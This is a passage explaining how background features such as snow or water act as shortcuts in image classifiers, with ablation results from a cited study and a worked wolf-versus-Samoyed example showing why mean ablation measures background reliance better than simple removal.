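Shared backgrounds, such as grass behind rabbits and squirrels or snow behind wolves and Samoyeds, probably produce matches that people misread. Huang and colleagues found that desert and grassland were among the less influential concepts for zebras. Kowal and colleagues found that more than half of a ResNet-50's late-layer concepts for "tow truck" mainly showed the background.

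A background is a shortcut if the classifier relies on it in place of the object and fails when one appears without the other. The match doesn't show whether this happens, and neither does a high importance score, because snow is real evidence for a wolf in most photographs. The researcher needs to test the classifier on images of both classes with and without the background, and examine the four groups separately.

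*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) provides such results for water birds and land birds, which appear on both kinds of background. The classifiers in the study predict the type of bird from concept scores. Removing the weights of the background concepts from one of them, without retraining, had very unequal effects on its performance, on a scale from 0 to 1:

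| Group | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| Land birds on water | +0.397 |
| Water birds on land | −0.232 |
| Water birds on water | −0.532 |

Land birds on water benefited because the water no longer counted against them. Water birds lost much of the support for their class, even on land. When the researchers instead retrained the classifier with bird concepts only, performance improved by 0.101 and 0.064 for the two groups with mismatched backgrounds. The bird concepts evidently contained enough information, but the old weights did not suit a classifier without backgrounds.

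For example, suppose a classifier prefers "white wolf" when the margin of "white wolf" over "Samoyed" is positive. A wolf's body adds 1 to the margin, a Samoyed's body subtracts 1, and snow adds 3. Training has also set a constant of −1.5, because so many wolves stand on snow.

| Photograph | Original margin | Snow removed | Snow set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
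| Wolf on grass | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Samoyed on snow | 0.5 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Samoyed on grass | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1 |

The original classifier labels each animal correctly on its usual background and incorrectly on the other animal's. Removing snow corrects the label for the Samoyed on snow but makes the classifier call every wolf a Samoyed, because the constant is still set for scores that include snow. Wolves do have other distinguishing features in this example, but a researcher who saw only this result might conclude that they don't.

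The last column shows the results of replacing the contribution of snow with its average, which is 1.5 if half the photographs show snow. All four animals are then classified correctly. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* describes this kind of replacement, called mean ablation, for models that combine images and text. Mean ablation better measures what each class would lose without the background because it removes the differences between images without shifting all the scores in one direction.

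The wolf on grass is a control that tests whether the direction represents only snow. It has no snow behind it, so removing a pure snow direction should leave its margin unchanged, as in the third column. If the margin changes, the direction probably includes some feature of the animal, such as white fur, and part of the drop in margin that seems to come from removing the background comes from removing that feature.
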